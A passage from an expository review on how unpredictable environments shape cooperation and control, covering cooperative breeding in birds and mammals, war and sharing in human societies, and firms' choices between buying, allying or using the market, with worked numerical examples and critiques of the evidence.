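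The two benefits lead to different decisions about whom to admit. Suppose a breeder raises 1 chick alone, and a newcomer would raise 0.4 in the breeder's group. If the newcomer stays out, it has a chance *p* of finding a territory and raising 1 chick there. If it joins, it reduces the breeder's own output to 0.9 when the group mainly shares a territory, but increases that output to 1.5 when members mainly help each other. Shen and Rubenstein use these values to illustrate their argument, and the table shows the result of applying Hamilton's rule to them.

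| Main benefit and newcomer | Breeder gains by admitting it if *p* is | Newcomer gains by joining if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Shared territory, sibling or offspring | below 20% | below 35% |
| Shared territory, stranger | (never) | below 40% |
| Shared work, sibling or offspring | (any value) | below 65% |
| Shared work, stranger | (any value) | below 40% |

A breeder that mainly needs its territory should turn away every stranger, and even its own offspring when their chance of finding a territory is between 20% and 35%, although the offspring would do better to stay. A breeder that needs helpers should instead accept anyone willing to join, which may explain why groups in variable places more often include non-relatives. The evidence is limited, because Griesser and colleagues had too few species with unrelated helpers to analyse their climates statistically.

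Resource defence is a form of control in which relatives cooperate to exclude other animals from food and nest sites. According to Shen and Rubenstein, it is more typical of stable places than of unpredictable ones, because a territory is worth defending only if it will still be productive later. Collective action can also be directed against competitors. At low elevations, where burying beetles face intense competition from other species, groups benefit because they compete better than pairs can.

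Field studies support both mechanisms. Seychelles warblers began to help only when their population had grown so large that some birds couldn't get a territory. Pied kingfisher helpers make more difference at Lake Victoria than at Lake Naivasha, because the fish in Lake Victoria are harder to catch and less nutritious. But this difference is permanent, so the kingfishers are evidence about harshness, not unpredictability.

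The framework could become too flexible, since it allows cooperation in both stable and variable climates. Shen and Rubenstein criticise an earlier theory for defining its terms so broadly that researchers could fit it to almost any result afterwards. Their own framework avoids this problem only if researchers identify the benefit independently of the climate. For example, opening up good territories nearby should draw helpers away from a group based on resource defence.

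### Helping as bet-hedging

In the models of risk sharing, pooling could not reduce the damage from a shock that struck everyone. Helpers might reduce it in another way, by finding enough food in a drought to save a brood that its parents would have lost. Kennedy, Higginson and colleagues (2018), in *Altruism in a volatile world*, extended Hamilton's rule to include this benefit. On their version, helping spreads if

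*r*(*b* + *v* × *b*′) > *c* + *v* × *c*′.

The terms *r*, *b* and *c* mean the same as before, with *b* and *c* averaged across different kinds of year. The new terms measure variation:

- *v* is the standard deviation of the population's average reproductive success across different kinds of year, divided by its mean.
- *b*′ is how much help reduces the recipient's volatility, counting only variation that rises and falls with the population's success.
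- *c*′ is how much helping increases the helper's own volatility, measured in the same way.

An extra chick is worth more in a bad year because it competes with fewer others. In one of Kennedy and colleagues' examples, good and bad years are equally common, and an unaided animal has 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad one. Help adds 1.5 offspring in bad years and removes 0.2 in good ones, an average gain of 0.65, and the helper gives up 0.5 every year. With a relatedness of 0.5, the original rule gives 0.5 × 0.65, or about 0.33, which is less than the helper gives up. But *v* is 0.6 when helpers are rare, and help reduces the recipient's volatility from 1.5 to 0.65, so *b*′ is 0.85. The left side of the new rule is then 0.5 × (0.65 + 0.6 × 0.85), or 0.58, which is more than 0.5, so helping spreads.

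Helping becomes less advantageous as it spreads. If every animal helped, each would have 3.3 offspring in good years and 2 in bad ones. The population's success would vary much less, so *v* would drop to about 0.25 and the left side to 0.43, and helping would become a disadvantage. By the same arithmetic, the population settles when about half its members help.

The result also requires that animals can't reliably predict what kind of year is coming without having substantially fewer offspring. Kennedy and colleagues added a type of animal that helps only when it expects a bad year and has 0.1 fewer offspring because of this flexibility. Animals that always helped could still spread when the flexible type predicted correctly 75% of the time. The flexible type outcompeted them when its predictions were always right, unless its loss rose to 0.3 offspring. Variation between years can therefore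 favour helping in bad years, but it favours helping every year when animals can't predict it. One species of paper wasp cooperates in both kinds of year, although field data suggest that this is beneficial only in droughts.

Kennedy and colleagues also modelled bees that suffer parasites in some years and can protect their broods by nesting with a sister. If parasites were rare in 40% of years, then under the original rule, selection would favour cooperation only if a lone bee had at least 21 times as many offspring in those years as in the others. When they included the effects of volatility, a threefold difference was enough. The calculation shows what could happen, but it isn't evidence that the bees evolved that way.

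### When help arrives

An exact version of the rule shows that reducing variance isn't always an advantage. In *Altruism and natural selection in a variable environment*, dos Santos, Downing and colleagues (2024) take the net effect of helping, −*c* + *rb*, in each kind of year and divide it by the population's average success in that year to find how much it matters to selection. Helping is expected to increase in the next generation if the result, averaged across all years, is positive. Selection for helping therefore depends on whether help arrives when the population is doing badly.

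One example involves help that harms the recipient in good years and rescues it in bad ones. Good and bad years are equally common, and the helper gives up 0.25 offspring in either. Relatedness is 0.5, and only 1% of animals help.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring without help | 4 | 1 |
| Offspring with help | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Net effect of helping (−*c* + *rb*) | −2 | +1.5 |
| Population average | 3.96 | 1.03 |
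| Net effect divided by population average | −0.50 | +1.45 |

Help leaves the recipient's average at 2.5 offspring but raises its variance from 2.25 to 4. The bottom row still averages about +0.47, so helping spreads. The recipient does badly when everyone else does well, but it has 4.5 offspring when most animals have 1. This advantage is also temporary and, by the same calculation, disappears once about a third of the population helps, because help then evens out the difference between good and bad years.

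Kennedy and colleagues' formula gives the same answer, because their *b*′ counts only variation that follows the population's, and the recipient's variation now moves in the opposite direction. The two rules always agree on direction when there are two equally likely kinds of year, but they can disagree when there are more than two kinds.

In another of dos Santos and colleagues' examples, an animal has 8, 3 or 1 offspring in three equally common kinds of year, and help changes these to about 7.4, 4.3 and 0.35. The average stays at 4 and the variance falls slightly, from 8.7 to 8.3. This help is a small benefit by the shorter formula but harmful by the exact rule, even if the helper loses nothing, because the recipient loses offspring in the worst years, when they matter most. The shorter formula gave the wrong direction in about 5% of a large range of randomly chosen cases.

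### What the bird data show

To find out which effect matters in nature, dos Santos and colleagues collected breeding records from 17 populations of 15 cooperative bird species. They treated each year as a different environment and compared pairs that had helpers with pairs that didn't. Helpers reduced the variation in breeding success, relative to its average, in six species and increased it in nine. Weather records suggest that the study years weren't unusually steady.

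The researchers then calculated the average increase in breeders' reproductive success from help, and a second benefit called the volatility benefit. The volatility benefit is positive if help adds more to reproductive success in years when the population does badly than in years when it does well, and negative if the reverse is true. The average benefit was 0.58 and the volatility benefit was −0.04, with a 95% interval of −0.21 to 0.10. In 14 populations the volatility benefit was negligible, about 16 times smaller than the average benefit. In the other three, it was large enough to matter but negative.

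| Population | Breeding seasons | Average benefit | Volatility benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-browed sparrow weaver | 4 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Seychelles warbler | 21 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Galapagos mockingbird | 9 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Sociable weaver | 4 | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Chestnut-crowned babbler | 3 | 0.66 | −0.56 |

The sparrow weaver had the largest positive volatility benefit of the 17 populations, but this benefit was less than a sixth of the average benefit. Helpers in these species seem to matter mainly because breeders raise more young with them, not because they protect breeders in bad years.

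Both research teams examined the Galapagos mockingbird, which lives in a very unstable climate. The supplement to *Altruism in a volatile world* used records of 153 nests with helpers and 297 without. It put *b* at 0.3 and *v* at 0.92. If a bird that helps its sibling gives up as much as the sibling gains, and its own volatility doesn't change, helping spreads only if *b*′ is above 0.33. Kennedy and colleagues did not calculate *b*′ because the number of nests with helpers ranged from two in one year to 33 in another, and they couldn't separate real variation from chance differences between small samples.

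In dos Santos and colleagues' data, mockingbird helpers added more to breeders' success in years when the population was doing well. The average benefit of 0.26 and the volatility benefit of −0.30 sum to −0.04, so by the exact rule the help slightly reduced the breeders' success. This counts against the bet-hedging explanation in the species Kennedy and colleagues used to illustrate it. However, −0.04 is close to zero, both estimates are uncertain, and small samples may affect this calculation too.

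Most of the other estimates are no more reliable. Twelve of the 17 populations had records for five seasons or fewer, and two of the three large negative results come from only three and four seasons. Nobody knows how many offspring the helpers gave up, because some might have bred successfully alone and others might never have found a territory, so the data cannot be used to estimate *c* or *c*′. Treating each season separately may also overstate how much volatility matters to animals that breed over many years, because some of the variation between seasons averages out over their lives.

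The records also come from species in which helping is already established. In Kennedy and colleagues' theory, the volatility benefit is greatest when helpers are rare and shrinks as they spread. Birds might have started helping partly as a hedge and continued because helping raises more young. That would be hard to test with living birds. Kennedy and colleagues suggest looking at microbes, whose short generations leave less time for good and bad conditions to average out.

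### Superb starlings and banded mongooses

Long-term studies of single species can follow the same groups through good and bad years. Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of up to 50 on savanna where rainfall is highly unpredictable. *Spatiotemporal Environmental Variation, Risk Aversion, and the Evolution of Cooperative Breeding* (Rubenstein, 2011) reports, from ten years of records, that reproductive success varied less in larger groups, and interprets this as bet-hedging.

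In *Multiple benefits of alloparental care in a fluctuating environment*, Guindre-Parker and Rubenstein (2018) compared 162 starling nests over 13 years. Nests with more helpers produced more fledglings, and the advantage was about the same in wet and dry seasons and on good and poor territories. Mothers with more helpers also made fewer feeding trips. Helpers seemed to protect chicks mainly from predators, although the reduction in predation was not statistically significant on its own.

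This suggests that the starlings benefit from help whatever the weather. Guindre-Parker and Rubenstein see this as support for the idea that cooperation evolved to cope with variable conditions, since breeders can't know which kind of season is coming. But they acknowledge that a benefit that is the same size in all conditions is hard to distinguish from a general advantage of having helpers. To tell them apart, they would need to compare groups of the same species that face different amounts of variation.

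Marshall, Sanderson and colleagues (2016), in *Variable ecological conditions promote male helping by changing banded mongoose group composition*, come closer to isolating variability. They followed banded mongooses in Uganda for 14 years and included the average and the variability of the previous year's rainfall in the same models. Mongooses take turns guarding the group's pups in a den while the others search for food. Older males did more of this babysitting after years with more variable rainfall, while average rainfall made no difference.

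Bet-hedging doesn't easily explain that result. Rubenstein's hypothesis predicts that subordinates will help more in variable conditions, because breeding is riskiest for them, but in this species the subordinates are the younger animals. Having more babysitters improved a litter's chance of surviving, but the benefit was no greater after variable years than after steady ones.

Marshall and colleagues think the males helped more because they had fewer chances to mate. Females that had gained little weight were more likely to die in variable years, while variability had no effect on male survival. This left groups with a higher proportion of males, and older males, who normally father more of the pups, had less to lose by babysitting. The explanation fits the facts but is partly inferred, because the babysitting model included the number of adults in a group but not the sex ratio. If it is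 right, unpredictability increased cooperation by reducing the number of potential mates rather than by making insurance more valuable.

Banded mongooses also use force against members of their own group. Females sometimes drive other females out or kill their pups. An early study of eight evictions suggested that rainfall affected when they happened, but Marshall and colleagues cite a later analysis of 47 evictions in which rainfall did not predict them.

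## Records of human societies and states

The long-term animal studies followed the same groups through steady and variable years. Research on human societies more often compares different societies, each at a single point in time, using accounts by ethnographers, who live among a people and describe their way of life. These accounts cover hunters, herders, farming villages and kingdoms. Many of these societies had no government to help them after a flood or stop them from attacking their neighbours.

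### Natural disasters and war

Ember and Ember (1992), in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War*, asked why some societies fought more often than others. They describe their method in a later article, *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004). They began with a standard sample of 186 largely pre-industrial societies. Two coders independently used a five-point scale to rate how often each society was at war. The coders also rated the threat, over a 25-year period, of unpredictable floods, droughts and pests that destroyed food. The Embers excluded ratings on which the coders differed widely, and generally excluded societies that an outside power had forced to stop fighting.

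More than 70% of the remaining societies fought every year, either seasonally or constantly, and fewer than 10% fought rarely or never. Societies with any threat of disaster fought more than those with none. Among societies without a state, the correlation between the threat of disaster and war was 0.71, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The Embers then added a measure of how strongly parents taught children to mistrust others, for example by warning them about witches. A one-standard-deviation difference in the threat of disaster was associated with a difference of 0.59 standard deviations in the frequency of war, compared with 0.30 for mistrust. Together, the two measures accounted for half the variation in war across the whole sample and two-thirds of it among non-state societies.

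Chronic scarcity, such as a hungry season every year, did not significantly predict war. Disasters make the food supply more variable and also lower its average, but if the lower average caused the wars, chronic scarcity should have predicted them too. This is fairly good evidence that unpredictability contributes to war, though the Embers acknowledge that a yearly hungry season may kill fewer people than a disaster does.

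Societies that faced the threat of disaster but had none during the 25 years fought about as often as societies that had one. Victors almost always took land or other resources, even when they weren't short of anything. The Embers conclude that people went to war to protect themselves in advance against losses they expected but couldn't predict. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, by contrast, a group attacks during a drought because it then has less to lose at home.

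There are other ways to read the correlation. The coders' scale of overall war frequency doesn't separate attacking from being attacked, so some disaster-prone societies may have been victims. War can also turn a dry year into a disaster if people have abandoned fields near the enemy or lost their stores to raiders. The Embers grouped the disaster ratings into two categories, "no threat" and "some threat," after finding that the relationship wasn't a straight line. This may have made the correlation look stronger than it would in a new sample.

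Captured land is also imperfect insurance. A neighbour's field may escape a local flood, but it will probably suffer from the same regional drought.

Carol Ember and other researchers later repeated the comparison with about 40 cultures in eastern Africa. The results, which Ember summarised in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, generally confirmed the link between unpredictable resources and frequent war. It was less clear whether resource problems led victors to take more from the defeated, and the relationships generally ran in opposite directions in state and non-state societies. The Embers had earlier suggested that disasters predict war less well in states because governments can move food between districts and because states also fight over other resources. This could explain why the relationship would be weaker in states, but not why it would be reversed.

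### Disasters and sharing

Researchers have also used the Embers' disaster ratings to help explain cooperation. Skoggard, Ember, Pitek and colleagues (2020), in *Resource Stress Predicts Changes in Religious Belief and Increases in Sharing Behavior*, studied 96 societies from the same standard sample. Where resource stress was greater, people customarily shared more food and labour beyond their own households. *Our Better Nature* (2018), by Ember, Skoggard and others, had already reported more sharing where shortages were worse.

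Religious belief did not explain why societies under resource stress shared. People who fear a god that punishes selfishness might share more, and resource stress did predict belief in moralising high gods and in gods who use the weather to help or harm the food supply. But societies with moralising high gods did not share significantly more.

Insurance is therefore a plausible motive for sharing, though not the only one. Hungry neighbours may also press harder for a share, and a household with plenty may give in to avoid a quarrel. The link between "resource stress" and sharing may also partly reflect harshness rather than unpredictability, because the Embers' ratings of resource problems cover chronic scarcity as well as famine and disaster.

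### Whether the same societies did both

In the slides for a 2015 workshop, *Do natural hazards transform culture?*, Ember explained that the team would first code the roughly 100 societies with reliable disaster ratings. The findings on war and sharing therefore come largely from the same societies. Even so, disaster-prone societies might all have done both, or some might have shared while others raided. If the threat of disaster has a correlation of 0.71 with war and 0.3 with sharing, the correlation between war and sharing could be anything from −0.46 to 0.88.

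Some overlap between sharing and fighting is almost certain, because war was so common. If 70% of societies fought every year and half shared widely, at least 20% must have done both. A better test would compare societies under the same threat to see whether those that shared more also fought more. Researchers could do this with the existing ratings, but they would also need to know who received the food, because sharing "beyond the household" could mean feeding the family next door or helping a village several days' walk away.

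The boundary between friends and enemies was often very local, so a family could share with one village and fight another. In about half the societies that ethnographers have described, the largest political unit was a single band or village, so the Embers' definition of war includes fights between villages that spoke the same language.

Detailed accounts of single societies can show how people combine cooperation and control. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, describe research on the Turkana, herders in East Africa who raid their neighbours for cattle. The Turkana build coalitions by promising reluctant men an attractive share of the animals. The raids depend on this cooperation and also supply the cattle that reward it. But the prospect of many cattle would attract men in a predictable environment too.

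The Embers and the political scientist Bruce Russett found less war within societies where more adults took part in community decisions, where people could remove leaders peacefully, and where the losers of a dispute didn't leave to form a new community. Their regression did not include the threat of disaster, so it doesn't show whether such communities responded to unpredictability with less violence. It does suggest that living in a particular place doesn't automatically lead to fighting.

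### Partners in other places

Some societies have customs that extend help well beyond the village. *Does Scarcity Lead to Selfishness?* (Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk, 2021) describes *hxaro*, a custom in which the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari Desert, exchange small gifts with partners in distant places. The gifts are worth little in themselves, but they maintain relationships of mutual aid. When food or water runs short in one place, people can ask for help from partners elsewhere, some of whom may have more.

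The *osotua* (literally "umbilical cord") partnerships of the Maasai do the same for herders, and the gifts create no debt. This matters most to someone who has two bad years in a row, because he has had no time to repay the first gift and a partner who insisted on repayment might refuse him a second. This fits the earlier herding simulation, in which giving according to need kept more herders going than keeping track of debts.

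Both customs insure people against what they can't control without giving them power over anyone, since partners can say no. But sharing does not require an especially unpredictable environment. Hunter-gatherers in the forests of Central Africa have fairly reliable food supplies, yet they are as well known for sharing as those in the Kalahari. They also share more than farmers in the same forests, who rely more on trade and on food stored for their own households.

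Money is easy to save, so it can replace partners. Maasai households that depend less on herding put less effort into rebuilding other people's herds and exchange fewer gifts. Among the Fulani, a herding people in Nigeria, some households have grown rich while others have stayed poor. Risk pooling has declined, and relationships between patrons and dependent clients have become more common. The richer members of the laboratory groups behaved similarly when only they could afford private protection. In both cases, inequality allowed some people to manage without equal partners and left the others with less choice.

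### When everyone is in need

Distant partners cannot help if they have lost everything too. If a drought ruins the whole region one year in twenty, people who rely on partners within it have at least a 5% chance each year of finding nobody able to help, however many partners they have.

Townsend lived among the Ik of northern Uganda for all of 2016 and parts of the next two years, and found that they shared routinely and reported sharing more when times were hard. The Ik had earlier become a famous example of selfishness under scarcity. In *The Mountain People* (1972), the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described relatives snatching food from one another and parents abandoning small children, and he believed that constant scarcity had produced a selfish culture. Turnbull had arrived in the mid-1960s during an exceptional drought and famine, after the Ik had lost rich hunting grounds to a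 national park. Townsend and colleagues argue that he mistook the behaviour of starving people for their culture.

Experiments support this account of the modern Ik. When researchers gave them money that they could share with an anonymous stranger, they gave about as much as people elsewhere do. They gave far more than usual when the researchers said the stranger was needy and reminded them of the *kijawika*, earth spirits that reward generosity and punish selfishness. Because the researchers changed both things at once, the result doesn't show which one increased giving.

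The Maasai suffered a similar catastrophe, which they call *Emutai* ("the wiping out"), in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Droughts and epidemics killed people and livestock, and starvation, social breakdown and warfare followed. When conditions improved, *osotua* partnerships returned.

People may first share more and then less as the same crisis gets worse. The anthropologist Robert Dirks found this pattern in accounts of famines from many societies. Early in a shortage, people become alarmed and often help each other more, but after long starvation they save their strength for finding food. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota during the Second World War, 36 volunteers lost over a quarter of their body weight and became irritable, withdrawn and obsessed with food. Because they had agreed to the diet in advance, their behaviour is evidence about the effects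 of hunger but not of surprise. Famines combine shared shocks with extreme harshness, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the collapse of sharing among the Ik and Maasai.

### Which states attack

States have larger reserves than villages and better records. De Dreu and colleagues followed their contest experiments with an analysis of disputes between states from the nineteenth century to 2010. In each dispute, the aggressor wanted to change the existing situation, for example by moving a border, and the target did not. The researchers measured how much each state's economy and temperature had varied during the ten years before the dispute. They fitted a straight line to each ten-year record and calculated the standard deviation around that line, so steady decline or steady warming did not count.

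Aggressors had more variable economies and temperatures than their targets. The article's text gives a sample size for each of these two measures, but its figure caption gives them the other way round.

| Variation over the previous ten years | Aggressors compared with targets | Standard error | Pairs according to the text | Pairs according to the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.65 | 0.15 | 1,053 | 1,427 |
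| Temperature | +0.093 | 0.016 | 1,427 | 1,053 |

The text is more likely to be right than the caption, because economic records from the nineteenth century are scarcer than temperature estimates. The total number of disputes also differs, at 1,447 in the text and 1,474 in the caption. These discrepancies are unlikely to overturn the results, since the differences between aggressors and targets are both more than four times their standard errors. If the coefficients are in the measures' own units, aggressors' economies deviated from their trends by about 0.65 percentage points more than their targets' did, and their temperatures by about a tenth of a degree more.

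It is much less certain that variability caused the attacks. Temperatures vary more from year to year far from the equator and far from the sea, so the temperature result could arise if aggressors tended to have more northerly or inland capitals. Many disputes were between neighbours, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Poor economies that rely on farming or a few exports are often more volatile than rich ones, and differ from them in many other ways that could affect foreign policy. Preparing for war can also disrupt a country's economy, so some of the economic volatility could be an effect of planned attacks, but this can't explain the temperature result.

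Comparing each state with itself over time would help test whether unpredictability leads to aggression. If it does, conditions should be more variable in the decade before a state starts a dispute than in decades when the same state stays at peace. De Dreu and colleagues compare aggressors with their targets, which can show at most which side had the more variable conditions, not whether variability made a dispute more likely. Their measure also counts a regular five-year cycle as variation, even if the government could predict it.

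### Bad years and variable climates

Studies that follow one place over time avoid the problem of latitude, because the place's latitude stays the same. Ember's slides cite a 2013 analysis by Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel that combined 60 such studies, and summarise the finding as more violence of all kinds where the climate was more unpredictable. But such studies usually test whether violence rises when a place is hotter, drier or wetter than normal. That is the effect of a particular shock, which can differ from the effect of living with greater variability.

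A study that only compares dry years with normal ones can't show whether more variable rainfall increases raiding, because that also depends on what happens in wet years. Suppose a district has 10 raids in a normal year, 14 in a dry year and 6 in a wet one. If an equal mix of dry and wet years replaced the normal ones, the district would still average 10 raids a year, even though drought increases raiding. If wet years had 12 raids instead of 6, the average would rise to 13.

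People may also change their behaviour because they expect variation, as the Embers believe the warring societies they studied did. Comparing one year with the next would miss this effect, since people fear disaster in good years as well as bad.

Researchers disagree even about the effects of single shocks. *Climate variability and conflict risk in East Africa, 1990–2009* (2012), which used records of 16,359 violent events, attributed the contradictory results of earlier studies partly to their different measures of conflict and different statistical models. Rain may have opposite effects on the numbers of cattle raids and civil wars, and a national average can hide a drought in one province.

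Some violence increases when rain is plentiful. *Conservancies, rainfall anomalies and communal violence* found that unusually wet periods made violence between communities more likely in parts of East Africa with conservancies, where restrictions on land use can add to competition for pasture. The paper suggests that scarcity leads people to fight over access to resources, while abundance gives them an opportunity to pursue other aims. In Kenya's Marsabit District, Witsenburg and Adano (2009) likewise found that livestock raids tended to kill the most people in wet years and wet months. These cases are hard to explain if people fight mainly because they have less to lose in a drought. They also don't establish that variability itself increases violence, because that would require dry periods to be more violent than normal ones too.

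Longer histories have a different weakness, which is that some centuries left better records than others. Ember's slides include a study of early Korea by B. W. Kang that counted environmental stresses and wars in each century. Such counts can rise together because climate affects war, but also because better records include more of both.

### Strict norms within a society

Groups can also respond to danger by controlling their own members. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011) call a culture "tight" if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if it has weak norms and more tolerance. They surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Participants rated six statements about their country, such as that people almost always complied with social norms. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6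 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan.

The table shows how some national characteristics correlated with tightness after the researchers adjusted for national income per person.

| National characteristic | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones, droughts and other disasters | 0.47 |
| Threats to territory from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
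| Retention of the death penalty | 0.60 |
| Autocratic rule | 0.47 |
| Murder rate | −0.45 |
| Share of people who join petitions, protests and similar actions | −0.40 |

A correlation of 0.47 means disasters and tightness share about 22% of their variation. With only 33 nations, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.70. Food deprivation measures harshness, and frequent disasters aren't necessarily unpredictable, since a country may have a cyclone season every year. Crowding in 1500, which had the strongest correlation, doesn't measure unpredictability either. Gelfand and colleagues also warn that causes probably run in both directions. An autocratic government may make norms stricter, and strict norms may make autocracy easier to maintain.

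Tight norms can support cooperation. *Ecological and cultural factors underlying the global distribution of prejudice* cites evolutionary models and behavioural evidence that groups become tighter under threat because strict norms discourage defection and help people coordinate. A village that must repair a dyke before the next flood benefits if everyone turns up, and the threat of punishment can ensure that they do. The paper also proposes that tightness increases prejudice against people who seem to disturb the social order, such as members of a minority religion. The murder and protest figures fit both parts of this account, since people in tight nations are less likely to kill one another and less likely to challenge their rulers.

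Who benefits also depends on who controls the resources. Ember's slides report that, in a small exploratory sample, hazards that destroy food were associated with "exclusionary" political systems, in which leaders control outside trade and other sources of wealth and provide few public goods. Such leaders could use stored food to rescue their followers after a disaster or to keep hungry people dependent on them.

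## Studies of firms facing uncertain markets

A firm that relies on one supplier is exposed in much the same way as a family that relies on a ruler's granary, but it usually has more alternatives. Suppose a maker of electric bicycles buys all its motors from one factory, and deliveries become erratic. The maker can hold more motors in stock (self-insurance), add a second supplier, or write a contract with penalties for late delivery. It can form an alliance with the factory, in which the two firms plan together and rely partly on trust. Or it can buy the factory, which is the commercial form of absorbing an unpredictable actor. This is a milder kind of control than conquest because the buyer normally pays the owners, but the factory can no longer decide for itself whom to supply.

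### Why a firm might buy, ally or wait

The sociologist James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that firms try to shield their core work from disturbance. A factory runs best at a steady pace, so managers stockpile materials, offer discounts in slack months and ration output in busy ones. If that isn't enough, they may bring the activity causing the disturbance inside the firm.

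Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik put more weight on power in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which set out resource dependence theory. A firm is vulnerable to whoever controls something it can't do without. It can reduce this dependence through alliances, shared directors or, most completely, mergers. Shared directors can help cooperation as well as control. *Cooperative or Controlling?* (1999) suggests they can help settle executives' doubts about a possible alliance partner.

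Transaction cost economics, which began with Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, is about the cost of making and enforcing deals. *Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006) sets out its reasoning. Firms should normally buy on the open market, because competition keeps suppliers efficient. But if the bicycle maker has paid for tools that fit only one factory's motors, the factory can demand better terms because its customer can't easily leave. Uncertainty adds to the danger because a contract can't cover every event. The theory therefore predicts ownership when uncertainty and specialised assets occur together, since a firm with ordinary assets can switch suppliers. Williamson expected alliances to cope badly with uncertainty because partners need each other's consent to change course, which takes time.

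In real options theory, by contrast, commitment is the danger. An option is a right, but not a duty, to do something later. A firm that doesn't know what an investment will be worth should start with a small one, which it can expand or abandon as it learns more. An unpredictable market can therefore be a reason to buy a supplier or not to, depending on what the firm is uncertain about.

### A buyer facing two kinds of uncertainty

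Suppose the motors for a new bicycle will be worth $10 million to a bicycle maker, and only one factory can produce them. If the maker buys the factory for $7 million, which it can't recover, it makes a profit of $3 million. If it forms an alliance instead, it spends $1 million on setup and the factory promises to supply the motors for $5 million, which leaves a profit of $4 million. But there is a chance *p* that the factory will break its promise and demand the full $10 million, in which case the maker loses the $1 million it spent on setup.

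The alliance earns 4 − 5*p* million dollars on average, so buying is better if *p* is above 20%. If another factory could supply the motors for $6 million, a broken promise would cost the maker only $1 million, and the alliance would earn at least as much as buying, however unreliable the first factory was. Doubt about the supplier therefore favours ownership in this example only because the maker has no other supplier.

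Suppose demand is also uncertain, and the motors will be worth either $2 million or $18 million with equal chance, so the average is still $10 million. An ally can see demand before ordering, so in a bad market it loses only the $1 million it has already spent, while an owner has paid the full $7 million either way.

| Chance that the factory breaks its promise | Average profit from alliance, steady demand | Average profit from alliance, uncertain demand | Average profit from buying |
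|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.0m | $5.5m | $3.0m |
| 10% | $3.5m | $4.85m | $3.0m |
| 30% | $2.5m | $3.55m | $3.0m |
| 50% | $1.5m | $2.25m | $3.0m |

With a 30% chance of a broken promise, the maker should buy the factory if demand is steady and form an alliance if it is not. Uncertain demand raises the threshold for buying from a 20% chance of a broken promise to about 38%. The alliance has this advantage because the maker can leave it. If the maker could resell the factory for $5 million in a bad market, buying would earn $4.5 million on average and would again be the better choice at 30%. A factory owner who expected cancelled orders might also charge more for the alliance.

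Demand becomes more variable while its average stays the same, but a higher chance of a broken promise makes the alliance's return less predictable and also lowers its average. The example compares only average profits, so it doesn't assume that the maker dislikes risk. Transaction cost economics doesn't assume this either.

### What 200 studies found

Geyskens and colleagues combined 200 studies, with a total sample of about 91,000, and separated three kinds of uncertainty. Volume uncertainty means a firm can't forecast how much it will need, and technological uncertainty means it can't forecast what technical features it will need. Behavioural uncertainty means it can't easily check whether a partner has kept an agreement, much as players in noisy games couldn't see what their partners had intended.

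The table shows how strongly each feature predicts the choice of arrangement, with the other features held constant. A figure of 0.10 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature is associated with a shift of 0.10 standard deviations away from the open market.

| Feature | Ownership or authority instead of the market | Alliance instead of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised assets | +0.19 | +0.29 |
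| Volume uncertainty | +0.07 | −0.24 |
| Technological uncertainty | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Behavioural uncertainty | +0.13 | −0.05 |

Alliances and ownership are both more common when assets are specialised, but alliances are less common under all three kinds of uncertainty. Ownership is more common when firms can't check on their partners and less common when technology is hard to predict. This broadly matches the bicycle example, except that ownership is slightly more common when volume is uncertain. A firm that owns its supplier may find it easier to adjust production from month to month.

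Even that small effect may have little to do with ownership. The middle column also covers contracts that give one firm authority over another. The simple correlation with volume uncertainty was 0.15 for those contracts but only 0.02 for ownership. So firms that couldn't forecast their needs seem to have sought the right to instruct other firms more than they sought to buy them.

The results also varied widely between settings. The simple correlation between behavioural uncertainty and ownership or authority averaged 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about one in five settings has a negative correlation.

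A further weakness of this evidence is that alliances could themselves cause some of the low uncertainty linked to them. Researchers usually measured alliances by asking managers how closely they worked with a partner, and close partners can share forecasts, which makes volumes easier to predict.

Geyskens and colleagues found too few studies to compare alliances directly with ownership, the comparison most relevant to choosing between cooperation and control. The two columns come from largely different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of how alliances compare with ownership.

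### Whether uncertainty needs specialised assets

Transaction cost economics predicts, more specifically, that uncertainty leads to ownership mainly when assets are specialised. Only 21 studies of ownership or authority reported whether such features had a combined effect, and 10 found one. Geyskens and colleagues concluded that they couldn't rule out that there were no combined effects.

That conclusion is too pessimistic. The paper's test compared 10 out of 21 with half, but if there were no combined effects, only about 1 study in 20 should find one by chance, so it would take about 200 studies to produce 10 false positives. The true rate is uncertain, because researchers who found nothing may well have left the result out and some probably tested several combinations. Even so, the figures support the prediction more than the paper's test suggests.

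### Whether the choice pays

Firms with alliances performed better than those that relied on the market, with a coefficient of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for ownership or authority. These figures do not show that cooperation improves performance four times as much, because managers often rated both the alliance and its results in the same survey, and a manager whose alliance is going well is likely to describe it as cooperative. The ownership studies more often used a record of whether the firm owned the operation, rather than managers' ratings.

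Firms also choose their own arrangements. A company may buy a supplier because it already has capable managers and plenty of cash, and it would do well with or without the purchase. Geyskens and colleagues allowed for this statistically, but they point out that most of the underlying studies compared different firms. Such comparisons do not directly show how the same firm would have done if it had chosen differently.

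### Small stakes and familiar partners

Biotechnology firms often invest in products that may turn out to be worthless. In *Governance and uncertainty*, Folta (1998) examined 402 biotechnology transactions to see when firms preferred joint ventures and minority stakes to acquisitions. The results strongly supported the real options explanation, which holds that when a technology's value is uncertain, the cost of committing to it can outweigh the advantages of ownership.

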